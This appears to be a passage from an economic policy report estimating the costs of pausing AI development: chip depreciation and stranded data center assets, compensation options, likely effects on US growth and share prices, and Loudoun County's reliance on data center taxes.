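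A chip therefore keeps earning for more than three years, at least in the present market, but the critics are right that most of the money comes early. Zeoli followed an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network, and was in use 70 percent of the time. It earned $32,500 above its cash costs in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, half of its six-year total will have come from the first two years.

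### One campus, year by year

A five-year life for the computing equipment and 25 years for everything else give a middle estimate. Straight-line depreciation takes off the same amount each year. After three years, the equipment has two-fifths of its book value left and the rest of the campus has 22 twenty-fifths:

Equipment: $5.6 billion × 2/5 = $2.2 billion

Buildings and power: $2.6 billion × 22/25 = $2.3 billion

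Total after three years: $4.5 billion

After five years, the computing equipment's value has fallen to zero, and the buildings and power equipment are valued at $2.1 billion. The total then falls by only about $100 million a year unless the owner buys new chips.

The dispute over how long chips last matters most in the middle of this period. After three years, the campus has $2.3 billion of book value left if chips last three years and $5.1 billion if they last six. The gap narrows to $0.9 billion by the fifth year.

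Railways lose value far more slowly. Brightman notes that companies depreciated rail tracks and steel mills over 40 to 45 years. A railway depreciated over 45 years would keep 89 percent of its book value after five years, compared with 25 percent for the campus. An American reactor depreciated over its initial 40-year license would keep 88 percent. The roadbeds and bridges of a highway also last for decades. A government that wanted to close a railway cheaply would have had to wait a generation, whereas with a data center it could wait for the chips to age, provided the owner did not replace them.

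### Why the stake keeps growing

During a boom, owners replace old chips and add many more. Suppose an industry's spending on equipment grows by half each year, and each year's purchases are on average six months old by December. The table follows the book value of these purchases, using the same five-year life:

| Year of purchase | Price, $ billion | Book value this December | Book value next December |
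|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 122 | – | 109 |
| This year | 81 | 73 | 57 |
| Last year | 54 | 38 | 27 |
| Two years ago | 36 | 18 | 11 |
| Three years ago | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Four years ago | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 138 | 206 |

Purchases from the last two years make up 80 percent of this December's total. Every chip the industry already owns loses value over the following year, but the total still rises by half. Zeoli finds a similar pattern by counting chips. When the number in use grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of the chips are two years old or younger, compared with 33 percent when the number doesn't grow.

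If spending stopped growing and stayed level, the total would not fall either, but would settle at two and a half times yearly spending. It would fall only if spending dropped sharply. If the industry in the table bought nothing after this year, its total would fall from $138 billion to $97 billion in one year, $60 billion in two and $30 billion in three.

The same method gives a rough figure for the United States. If two-thirds of the $581 billion that Goldman Sachs gives for AI investment in 2026 goes to equipment, companies will spend about $390 billion on equipment this year. The book value in the table is 1.7 times the latest year's spending, and the same ratio would put the US book value at about $660 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because spending has recently grown by more than 50 percent a year, which leaves less older equipment relative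 to this year's purchases.

As long as companies keep buying chips, a government that waits for today's chips to wear out before acting will therefore face a larger loss. If it first stopped new purchases and then ordered closures three years later, the chips' remaining book value would be about a fifth of their original cost. The owners might still object strongly, because a ban on new chips would make the old ones scarce and keep their rents high.

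### A halt to construction

Unfinished sites would lose the most value in a construction halt, but less than their full planned cost, because developers usually install the chips near the end. A halt before then would strand at most the $2.6 billion for buildings and power on a standard campus, plus any penalties on equipment orders. If some chips had already arrived, the owner could send them to another site with room.

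Chip makers would lose far more in expected future sales than in existing assets. They hold few finished products that could be stranded, since Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *The Second Contract*, put Nvidia's inventory at about a third of a quarter. If the rule banned upgrades, chip makers would also lose replacement sales.

Owners of finished campuses could gain from a pause because scarce supply raises rents. In early 2026, server makers raised their prices so much that some operators delayed or abandoned new capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how the resulting shortage helped push up rents on older chips, and some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years before. At Zeoli's 6,132 working hours a year, the rise in rent from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour is worth about $4,000 a year per chip. Demand was also growing quickly in those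 months, so the shortage of new machines explains only part of the rise. A national construction ban would restrict supply much more than expensive servers did.

A halt could help some companies and hurt others. A company that rents out many existing chips on short contracts could raise its prices soon after a halt, while a developer with three half-built sites and no open ones might go bankrupt. The hyperscalers own a great deal of finished capacity, but they have planned so much more that most of them would probably still oppose a halt.

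### A cap on training

Under a cap on large training runs, owners could still use their chips for inference. theCUBE Research describes a chip's normal life as two years of training, two of demanding inference, and two of less urgent work, so a cap would move chips to the second stage early.

According to SemiAnalysis, the largest models run best on the newest machines, while older H100s can offer the best value for training. Some older chips might therefore be harder to move to inference than the usual sequence implies. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues, however, that demand for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can keep older GPUs useful. It finds that the cheapest suitable open models complete a task for about a fifth of the cost of comparable closed ones. Under a training cap, people could still use models they had already downloaded.

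All the capacity that training used to occupy would come onto the inference market at once, so rents would fall. The effect on owners is larger than the fall itself because running costs stay the same. Take an H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and costs $0.40 to run:

| Fall in rent | New rent per hour | Earnings above running cost | Loss of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.35 | $1.95 | – |
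| One-fifth | $1.88 | $1.48 | 24 percent |
| One-half | $1.18 | $0.78 | 60 percent |

Even in the last row, the owner would keep the chip running. Contracts would delay the loss for many owners. AI developers rent most of the largest clusters for four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis. They would go on paying for capacity they could no longer use as planned, though some might sublet it, as renters already do. The owner would face the lower market rent only when the contract ended or if the developer could not pay.

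In the longer run, a cap could reduce demand for inference by preventing new uses like the coding tools that raised rents in 2026. But existing models are good enough that businesses may take years to make full use of them, so demand could keep growing for a while under a cap.

### Limits on deployment and dismantling

A rule requiring approval for new models would strand little of the value at first, but an order to withdraw models already in use would strand nearly all of it, because the chips and buildings both depend on income from inference.

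Meta's losses would depend on how such an order was worded. Meta doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, and Rajgopal notes that it uses AI chips to rank advertisements. An order against chatbots wouldn't affect that work, but one against all large AI models might. CoreWeave has no advertising business to fall back on.

Dismantling a campus would write off its equipment, whatever the owner used it for, and if hundreds of campuses closed together, there might be too few buyers for their land and grid connections. Selling the chips abroad would be difficult. Cape Fear Advisors notes that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them from selling their GPU servers. A government that wanted fewer chips in use worldwide would also have a reason to block the sale.

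### Notice, contracts and replacement

Advance notice reduces the loss because chips can pay for themselves quickly. Zeoli's H100 recovered its $40,000 cost in about 17 months. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates roughly one year for newer machines. A rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. The large cloud companies charge $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent one. Those are list prices for a rack in constant use, and customers with large contracts pay less, so the real payback time is probably longer.

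Two years' notice of a pause might let most owners recover the cost of their existing chips, though not of their buildings. It would also give AI developers two years to train as much as possible, which would defeat a pause meant to prevent a dangerous model that someone could train within months. A government could avoid this by capping training immediately while letting owners earn money from inference until their chips wear out.

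A pause could also allow existing chips to run but forbid their replacement. That would cost the owner little on the chips, since each one would complete its useful life. The owner would lose more on the building, which still has $2.1 billion of book value when the first set of chips wears out and would earn much less without a second set. Owners would therefore oppose a ban on replacement even after their chips had worn out.

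Change-of-law clauses are contract terms that settle who pays if a new law makes a project impossible or more expensive. They move a loss from one party to another without reducing it, but they can reduce how much a pause would strand if the parties agree on them before building. A landlord that knows a ban would leave it with an empty campus will ask for higher rent or build less. Towns and states could similarly state in their tax agreements that a safety pause does not entitle the owner to compensation.

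### The price of a buyout

Compensation would move the loss from the owner to taxpayers. How much taxpayers would owe depends on how the government values a campus. Rajgopal distinguishes book value from three other measures: what a chip will earn for its present owner, what a buyer would pay for it, and what it would cost to replace its computing capacity.

Book value, forecast earnings and resale price each have a drawback as a basis for payment. Book value comes from audited accounts, but companies choose the number of years over which they depreciate their equipment. After three years, an owner using a six-year schedule would claim $2.8 billion for the equipment on a standard campus, while one using a five-year schedule would claim $2.2 billion for the same machines. Outsiders cannot check an owner's forecast of future earnings. The resale market for AI chips is thin, and a ban would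 destroy it, so the government would have to use prices from before the ban was announced.

The table shows one campus priced in three ways. The last column assumes that, over six years, the equipment earns as much per dollar of cost as Zeoli's H100 did. It then adds the book value of the buildings and power equipment.

| Years after opening | Equipment only, book value | Whole campus, book value | Whole campus, lost earnings |
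|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.6 billion | $8.2 billion | $16.7 billion |
| 1 | $4.5 billion | $7.0 billion | $12.1 billion |
| 2 | $3.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 3 | $2.2 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 4 | $1.1 billion | $3.3 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $2.1 billion | $3.8 billion |

The first price would suit a policy that removed the chips and left the owner a usable building. The last price is too high for a new campus because it relies on the very high rents of 2023. No buyer would have paid $16.7 billion for a campus that cost $8.2 billion to build. That price also treats a dollar earned in three years as worth a dollar today. At a discount rate of 12 percent, roughly the interest rate that xAI's chip vehicle pays, the equipment's remaining earnings after three years are worth $4.0 billion instead of $5.0 billion.

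For older campuses, lost earnings measure the owner's loss better than book value does. A five-year-old chip has no book value on this schedule, but its owner may expect another year or more of rent. The owner of a campus that age might reasonably refuse an offer of $2.1 billion.

Compensating the owner for a training cap would cost much less than buying the campus. If rents fell by a fifth after three years, the owner would lose about a quarter of the equipment's remaining earnings, or $1.2 billion before discounting. If rents fell by half, the loss would be $3.0 billion. If the government halted construction, it might have to compensate only the owners of unfinished campuses.

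A promise to compensate everyone would encourage companies to keep building, since taxpayers would cover the loss if a pause came. The government could limit this by paying only for equipment bought before a fixed date, such as the day it announced the policy, so that companies would bear the loss on anything they bought later.

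## Would the economy fall into recession if the building stopped?

A halt to data center construction would probably take about half a percentage point off American growth in the following year, which is too little to cause a recession by itself. Companies import most of the equipment, so most of the lost production would be in other countries. A fall in share prices is the greater danger, because the AI boom has made shareholders much richer and they have been spending part of their gains. If the halt cut share prices by a quarter or more, growth could fall close to zero, and a financial panic on top of that would make a recession likely.

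### Why AI's share of growth looks so large

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months. Opponents of restrictions have taken up the belief that only AI is holding one off. That belief rests largely on Furman's calculation that GDP, excluding investment in information processing equipment and software, grew at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

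Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy collected similar statements. Furman attributed 92 percent of the growth in demand in those six months to the same two categories. The Nobel laureate Paul Krugman thought the AI boom was driving most, and possibly all, of the economy's recent growth, and J.P. Morgan credited AI capex with 1.1 percentage points of growth. Van Nieuwerburgh made the strongest claim, in a Columbia Business School article: "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

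These figures mislead because GDP measures only what a country produces. Statisticians add up everything that people, companies and governments spend, then subtract the part that went on foreign goods:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

An imported server adds equally to investment and imports, and neither would have occurred without the data center. A calculation that removes the investment but still subtracts the import therefore makes the rest of the economy look weaker than it was. Furman's newer figures correct for this. Imports make up three-quarters of the spending above trend, so a halt would directly reduce GDP by only about 0.3 percent, not the full 1.3 percent.

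A strict ban might also stop some of the ordinary spending on computers and networks from before the boom. If all of that spending stopped, and imports made up the same share of it, the direct loss would be 2.5 percent × 0.25, or about 0.6 percent of GDP. That is an upper limit, since offices would still replace their computers.

Subtracting imports also shrinks AI's contribution to growth in most quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues found that, after this correction, technology investment supplied around 20 percent of growth in the first nine months of 2025. For the first quarter, the correction cut its contribution from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Consumer spending contributed far more over the nine months.

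At the Federal Reserve Board, Soto, Thieu and Allen made a similar estimate for the following quarters in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), counting investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that this investment added about 0.75 percentage points to annualized growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points even after subtracting imports, about a third of total growth of 2.1 percent.

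The last quarter of 2025 best supports Van Nieuwerburgh's remark, because the economy barely grew. The government currently estimates growth of 0.2 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Subtracting the 0.75 points would turn that into a decline, but subtracting the 0.14 points would leave growth just above zero. AI's 0.14 points were 70 percent of that quarter's growth but very little production, which is why a share of growth is a poor measure of dependence.

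Growth had reached 4.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reported from the first official estimate that companies' investment in computers had risen at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. But after the November revisions, the economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. Chinn's figures leave out the construction of the buildings, which is mostly domestic.

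The correction may be somewhat too large. Part of the price of an imported server is profit for Nvidia, an American company, and Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may not record all such income as American exports. But Furman thinks the trade data point to an import share even higher than 75 percent.

### What the Federal Reserve's model predicts

This arithmetic leaves out how the rest of the economy would respond to a halt. Interest rates might fall, for example, and builders might put up more houses. To include such responses, Furman used FRB/US, a model the Federal Reserve's staff has relied on for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. Its 284 equations describe how households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets affect one another. About 60 of them are estimated statistically from decades of data.

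Furman compared the actual economy with a simulated one in which data center spending stayed on its earlier trend instead of rising above it from mid-2024. Another simulation added the rise in share prices that came with the boom. The model's central bank adjusts interest rates gradually in response to inflation and to whether the economy is producing more than it can sustain. People in the model form expectations from past patterns in the data. Furman left out any productivity gains from AI, so the results cover only demand.

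| Simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3 percent | −0.1 points |
| Building and share prices, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6 percent | −0.3 points |
| Building alone, steady at 1.6 percent of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45 percent | −0.25 points |
| Building alone, rising by another 0.5 percent of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7 percent | −0.35 points |

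In the model, a bust has roughly the opposite effect of a boom. If the building ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. The economy grew by a little over 2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it would still be growing. If the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, reversing the reduction from the boom, about 500,000 more people would be out of work in a labor force of some 170 million.

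The effect is small partly because the boom has displaced other activity. The economy was already close to full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and held back housing and other construction. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power plants fell by 13 percent after adjusting for costs. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in some parts of the country could not find construction workers. If the building stopped, some of the workers and credit it uses would go to other projects.

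A halt might also give the Federal Reserve more room to cut interest rates, because several of its policymakers blame the buildout for higher prices of chips, electronics, electricity and copper (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, Associated Press). But it would take months for lower rates to lead to new apartment blocks, while a construction ban would send crews home immediately. The first few months would probably be worse than the yearly averages imply.

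Other economists also expect a slowdown rather than a recession. University of Hawaiʻi's *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reached that conclusion in October. Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact*, recommended Furman's simulation for seeing how parts of the economy interact. Furman says the simulation comes from one model and thinks a full answer would need several approaches.

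The simulation fits a halt to construction much better than an order to switch data centers off. Finished data centers sell services, and those sales also count toward GDP. The three largest public clouds took in about $350 billion in the four quarters before Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026, though much of that came from ordinary computing. They estimated that a year's sales from new AI data centers could be about as large as the cost of building them. A construction halt or a training cap would preserve most of this income, while a ban on using AI models would remove much of it.

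### How lower share prices would reduce spending

Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, points out that people mean two things when they say AI is keeping the country out of recession. Some mean the investment itself, and others mean the spending of people whose shares have risen. Economists call the second the wealth effect and measure it as how many cents yearly spending changes for each dollar change in wealth.

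Chinn used this method to check what a reversal would do (Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026)). On November 6, with share prices down, he worked out what would happen if they did not recover by the end of the year. Households would lose about $3 trillion. A Bank of France study by Bigot and Espic had put the wealth effect at 2.7 cents per dollar, which gives:

$3 trillion × 0.027 = $81 billion

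$81 billion ÷ $31.5 trillion = 0.3 percent of GDP

Consumer spending had grown by 2.5 percent over the previous year, so Chinn concluded that a loss of this size would not make the economy shrink if nothing else changed. Chinn describes this view as close to a consensus.

Consumer spending could slow even if share prices only stopped rising. Bigot and Espic attributed about half of the 2 percent growth in consumer spending in 2025 to rising share values, and that half would stop once prices leveled off. In August, Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimated that if household wealth failed to rise in 2026 after inflation, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. That is roughly twice the effect that Furman's model gives for the whole rise in AI shares. One reason is that the central bank in Furman's model offsets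 part of the change by moving interest rates, whereas Econbrowser's simpler calculation assumes no response. The Bank of France figure also covers all shares, not only those of AI companies.

In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens considers a larger fall, with share prices dropping from 40 times companies' earnings to 30 times. Households would lose about $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion less a year, or roughly 0.65 percent of GDP. Bivens adds that the true effect could be smaller, because prices might take more than a year to fall that far.

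Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has modeled the effect of a pause, which neither Chinn nor Bivens was estimating. In his scenario, an international agency slows AI progress to a fifth of its normal speed for two years from the start of 2028, and companies cut spending on training by 90 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 27.8 percent at once and is still down 17.6 percent after a year. The companies that develop the leading models lose 69 percent of their value, chip companies 56 percent and hyperscalers 34 percent. These losses depend on very strong assumptions about what investors would otherwise expect, including economic growth that rises to 30 percent a year by 2040 and AI revenue of $200 trillion in that year. McCluskey also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble and that regulation keeps progress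 at half speed after it ends. The fall in the index ranges from 19 to 36 percent depending on how central AI is to growth and how much its value depends on new training. The length of the pause matters much less. The index falls by 27.5 percent with a one-year pause and 29.6 percent with a four-year pause, because most of the loss comes from slower progress afterwards.

McCluskey's immediate fall would destroy about $20 trillion of share value. The table applies Chinn's 2.7 cents to that loss and divides each cut in spending by the 2026 GDP of $31.5 trillion:

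| Scenario | Loss of share value | Cut in yearly spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinn: prices stay down after early November | $3 trillion | $81 billion | 0.3 percent |
| Bivens: 40 times earnings to 30 times | $10 trillion | $200 billion | 0.6 percent |
| McCluskey: two-year pause | $20 trillion | $540 billion | 1.7 percent |

Adding the 0.3 percent of GDP from lost building to the last row gives 2 percent, about as much as the economy normally grows in a year. So growth could stop even without a panic, unless lower interest rates made up some of the difference. This total is on the high side, because GDP will be larger by 2028 and McCluskey expects share prices to regain more than a third of their losses within a year. Even so, the outcome depends far more on how investors react than on how many building sites close.

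Mitra and Rapach (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, calculated in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* how a fall of 25, 35 or 50 percent in the S&P 500 would affect consumer spending. The cuts in spending would be large by historical standards. They also found that spending responds more strongly to share prices than it used to.

On November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh described three possible futures for AI. In the best, productivity rises, workers and owners share the gains, and the country stays close to full employment. In another, growth is strong but automation puts more people out of work, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the scenario closest to the effects of a pause, investors lower their expectations after years of heavy spending, share prices fall, the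 economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably. Pringle's *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (2026) reports that Warsh called them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". They show that the central bank takes the possibility of such a downturn seriously, but they include no estimate of how likely it is, and none starts with a government ordering companies to stop building.

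### The fall in share prices in late 2026

A fall in share prices that autumn provided a small test. After the loss Chinn measured in early November, the Associated Press reported on November 16 that Nvidia was leading another sell-off in technology shares. Prices partly recovered late in the month, but over November the S&P 500 still fell by 3.1 percent and the Nasdaq index, which has more technology companies, by 3.8 percent. In *Tug-of-War*, Yardeni (2026) attributed the fall to investors' growing expectations that AI investment would collapse and the economy would slow, but thought investors had overreacted.

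The fall in share prices probably had other causes besides AI. The Associated Press also reported that inflation had accelerated in October and that many Federal Reserve policymakers supported further increases in interest rates, including one in December. Higher interest rates usually lower share prices, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from doubts about data centers.

CBS News' *Why are investors freaking out even as the U.S. economy surges?* described growth jumping while share prices swung up and down. The 4.3 percent growth was for July to September, before share prices fell, so it cannot show whether shareholders cut their spending afterwards. Imports of capital goods rose in October, so companies do not seem to have stopped buying equipment that month, though the early trade figures do not separate AI servers from other machines.

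The episode therefore shows that investors can lose some confidence in AI without causing a crisis. But it is weak evidence about the effects of a pause, because McCluskey's predicted fall is nine times as large as November's and would happen while construction was also stopping.

### Financial panic

A panic could turn a moderate loss into a recession, and none of these calculations accounts for panics well. In a panic, investors sell because they have to. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and borrowed $60 million to buy them, so its own stake is $40 million. If the shares fall by a quarter, the stake shrinks to $15 million. The lender may then demand repayment, forcing the fund to sell. Its sales lower prices further, which puts other borrowers in the same position.

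An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations modeled a 30 percent fall in American shares and found fairly mild longer-term effects under standard assumptions. But it warned that investors may copy one another's selling and that losses can spread between markets. Chinn similarly warns that a disorderly fall would increase uncertainty, which itself makes people and companies spend less. FRB/US probably understates these effects because its equations reflect how the economy has usually behaved, and financial panics are rare.

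Earlier crashes suggest that debt matters at least as much as how far share prices fall. American shares lost about a third of their value in 1987, and no recession followed. They lost almost half between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com boom, and the recession of 2001 was short and mild. Between 2007 and 2009 they lost more than half, which is not much worse, but banks had also lost heavily on mortgages and cut back on lending, and unemployment reached 10 percent.

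The AI boom was at first more like the dot-com boom, because companies paid for most of their investment out of profits, but growing debts have made it more like the years before 2008. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on November 10 that disappointing returns from AI could cause a large fall in share prices, and that complex financing makes it harder to judge which firms would default. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) put expected AI-related borrowing in 2026 at more than $800 billion. A sudden pause would hit many of these borrowers on the same day, whereas disappointing profits would probably emerge company by company.

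The Federal Reserve could respond by cutting interest rates and lending to sound firms that had run short of cash, as it did in 1987. To lend quickly, it would have to know which firms were sound, and the gaps in its data on AI lending would make that difficult.

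## Do the places that host data centers come to depend on them?

Places that host data centers can come to depend heavily on them, but mostly for taxes, because a finished data center employs few people. Loudoun County, Virginia, expected about $1.3 billion in taxes from data centers in 2026, and they supply close to 40 percent of its revenue. Its supervisors still voted in November to stop taking applications for new ones. The vote left finished data centers running and paying taxes. If a law closed them, or kept their owners from replacing old chips, the county would have to raise other taxes sharply or cut spending on schools.

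### Loudoun County's budget

Loudoun is a suburban county near Washington, D.C., with about 455,000 residents and more than 250 data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Developers built the first one nearly 30 years ago, when America Online and other early internet companies were moving in. Many of the buildings therefore do ordinary computing, so a pause aimed at AI might not affect them.

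The $1.3 billion estimate comes from The Bond Buyer's *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (2026). Figures for data centers' share of the county's money differ because they are based on different totals. Presenting the fiscal year 2026 budget, county administrator Tim Hemstreet put data centers at 38 percent of the general fund, which pays for ordinary public services (Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*). Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a civic group's summary of the following year's budget, gives 45 percent of local taxes and 69 percent of the increase in those taxes.

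Loudoun County's data center taxes mostly go into the same account as its other revenue, so nobody can trace them to a particular school or road. The county's budget for fiscal year 2027 totals $5.4 billion, including $2.1 billion to run the schools. It also raises employees' pay and cuts the tax on cars, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Homeowners benefit through low property taxes. *Loudoun's Evolution*, a March 2026 presentation by Buddy Rizer, the county's head of economic development, lists a rate of $0.805 per $100 of a property's value in Loudoun and $1.155 in neighboring Fairfax County. On a $760,000 house, the median price in Loudoun that February, the difference is about $2,700 a year.

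Data centers also cost the county little, because they bring in few residents who need schools or other services. The county estimates that they pay $26 in taxes for every dollar of services they use. In an earlier presentation, *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025), Rizer noted that data centers occupy less than 3 percent of the county's land.

### Why the revenue shrinks as equipment ages

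Loudoun taxes the equipment inside data centers at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, five times the rate on buildings and land. But the assessed value falls quickly. The county counts computers at roughly half of their purchase price in the first year and takes off another ten percentage points each year, down to a minimum of 10 percent. The table applies that schedule to Van Nieuwerburgh's standard 200 MW campus, assuming that the county assesses the buildings and power equipment at their cost of $2.6 billion:

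| Year | Share of equipment cost taxed | Tax on equipment | Tax on buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | $116 million | $21 million | $137 million |
| 2 | 40 percent | $93 million | $21 million | $114 million |
| 3 | 30 percent | $70 million | $21 million | $91 million |
| 4 | 20 percent | $46 million | $21 million | $67 million |
| 5 | 10 percent | $23 million | $21 million | $44 million |

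By the fifth year, the campus pays about a third of what it paid in the first. Marketplace's *What happens if "Data Center Alley" slows down?* (2026) explains that the county has had to keep approving new data centers to make up for such declines.

That is only partly true, because owners can also restore the revenue by replacing chips in existing buildings. If an owner replaced a fifth of the equipment every year, the equipment tax would settle at about $70 million, well below the first-year figure. Regular replacements are enough for a county that budgets on that lower level, but a county needs new sites to keep its revenue up if it budgets on the high early payments.

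Officials have found the timing of replacements hard to predict. In fiscal year 2018, Loudoun collected $195.2 million from the equipment tax, $40 million more than it budgeted, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019). A few years later it received $60 million less than expected, as Bacon reports in *Loudoun's Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* attributes an overestimate to owners upgrading their equipment more slowly than the county expected, mainly because of problems with the power grid. If hyperscalers now keep their chips longer, their hosts will collect less tax on those chips.

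### What a slowdown would cost Loudoun

In 2023 the supervisors set up a Revenue Stabilization Fund, aiming to hold a tenth of a year's data center taxes in reserve. It held $80 million by fiscal year 2025, and Hemstreet proposed adding $47.7 million the year after. That would bring the total to about $128 million, or five weeks of data center revenue. Robert Wertz, who assesses property for the county, told Marketplace that the fund is for "blips in the budget", and it could cover little more than that.

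Over the longer term, the county also aims to slow the growth of its spending. It is using some data center revenue to pay for construction projects instead of borrowing, so it will owe less interest if revenue later falls. Local taxes will cover $1.25 billion of its latest six-year building plan, compared with $903 million in an earlier one. The Loudoun County Preservation and Conservation Coalition thinks the supervisors backed the latest budget unanimously partly because they recognize that the buildout is coming to an end. In its *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023), the coalition had asked for stress tests of the county's finances.

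A rough stress test is possible from published figures. Data Center Frontier's *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* puts the assessed value of data center property at $42.3 billion in 2025. At the county's rate, that yields $340 million, which leaves about $960 million of the $1.3 billion to come from equipment. Suppose that owners bought this equipment evenly over five years. If they stopped buying any more, the equipment tax would fall by 27 percent in the first year and 60 percent by the third. In the 2026 budget, each extra cent on the property tax rate raised about $17 million. The last two columns show how far the county would have to raise the rate if it did not cut spending:

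| What happens | Lost revenue a year | New property tax rate | Added to the average homeowner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new sites, but owners keep replacing equipment | little, though growth ends | $0.81 | – |
| No equipment purchases, first year | $260 million | $0.95 | $1,200 |
| No equipment purchases, third year | $580 million | $1.14 | $2,700 |
| All data centers close | $1.3 billion | $1.56 or more | $6,000 or more |

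Even after three years without new equipment, Loudoun's homeowners would pay about the same rate that Fairfax's pay now. The increase would be unpopular, but a prosperous suburb can function at that rate, as Fairfax does. In the table, closing every data center nearly doubles the average bill, but the actual increase would be larger because the county would also lose taxable property. The other rows' estimates are probably a little high, because property values have risen since 2025 and each cent of the tax rate now raises more revenue.

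Some residents would accept higher taxes to stop the data centers. At a county meeting, a retired teacher told Marketplace she would pay up to $1,500 more a year. That would cover the first year without equipment purchases but not the third. Her view doesn't show how many residents agree, and others would object to a much smaller increase.

### Newer hosts

Stafford County, farther south in Virginia, is starting to depend on data centers that developers have not finished. FXBG Advance's *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers* reports that the county expects its general fund to grow by $163.6 million over five years, with 45 percent of that growth coming from data centers. Schools alone are expected to need another $89.2 million. Potomac Local News' *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* reports that consultants forecast gains of tens of millions of dollars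 a year by the mid-2030s from five approved campuses, but that supervisors were concerned about the incentives promised to Amazon. If a pause stopped those campuses, Stafford would lose money it had planned to spend but had not yet received. Changing those plans would be easier than closing schools that already have pupils.

Louisa County, northwest of Richmond, has used data center revenue to cut its tax on vehicles and other personal property. A county supervisor named Adams would rather give homeowners rebates than lower the property tax rate, because data centers would benefit from a lower rate too (Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*). Rebates would also be easier to stop if the revenue fell, since the county wouldn't have to raise a tax rate.

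Abilene, the Texas city that hosts OpenAI's Stargate campus, agreed to forgo most of the property tax on the site for years. A city that does this depends less on the data center at first, so it has less to lose if the owner leaves before the full tax begins.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centers has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend, according to Fortune's December 2026 article *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 0.2 percent of the American labor force. The effect on a small place can be far greater. When Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, it expected up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak, in a parish of about 20,000 people. Motels, restaurants and landlords there gain customers for a few years, then lose most of them when the campus is finished, even if no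 government orders a pause.

A region with a steady series of projects can keep its builders employed for much longer. In Loudoun, construction supplied 11.5 percent of jobs in 2024, about twice the national share, while the information sector supplied 3.7 percent (Rizer). Both figures include jobs unrelated to data centers, but they suggest that a construction halt would threaten more jobs in Loudoun than a cap on training would. Builders would be the first to lose work, and their unions and employers are already organized to lobby.

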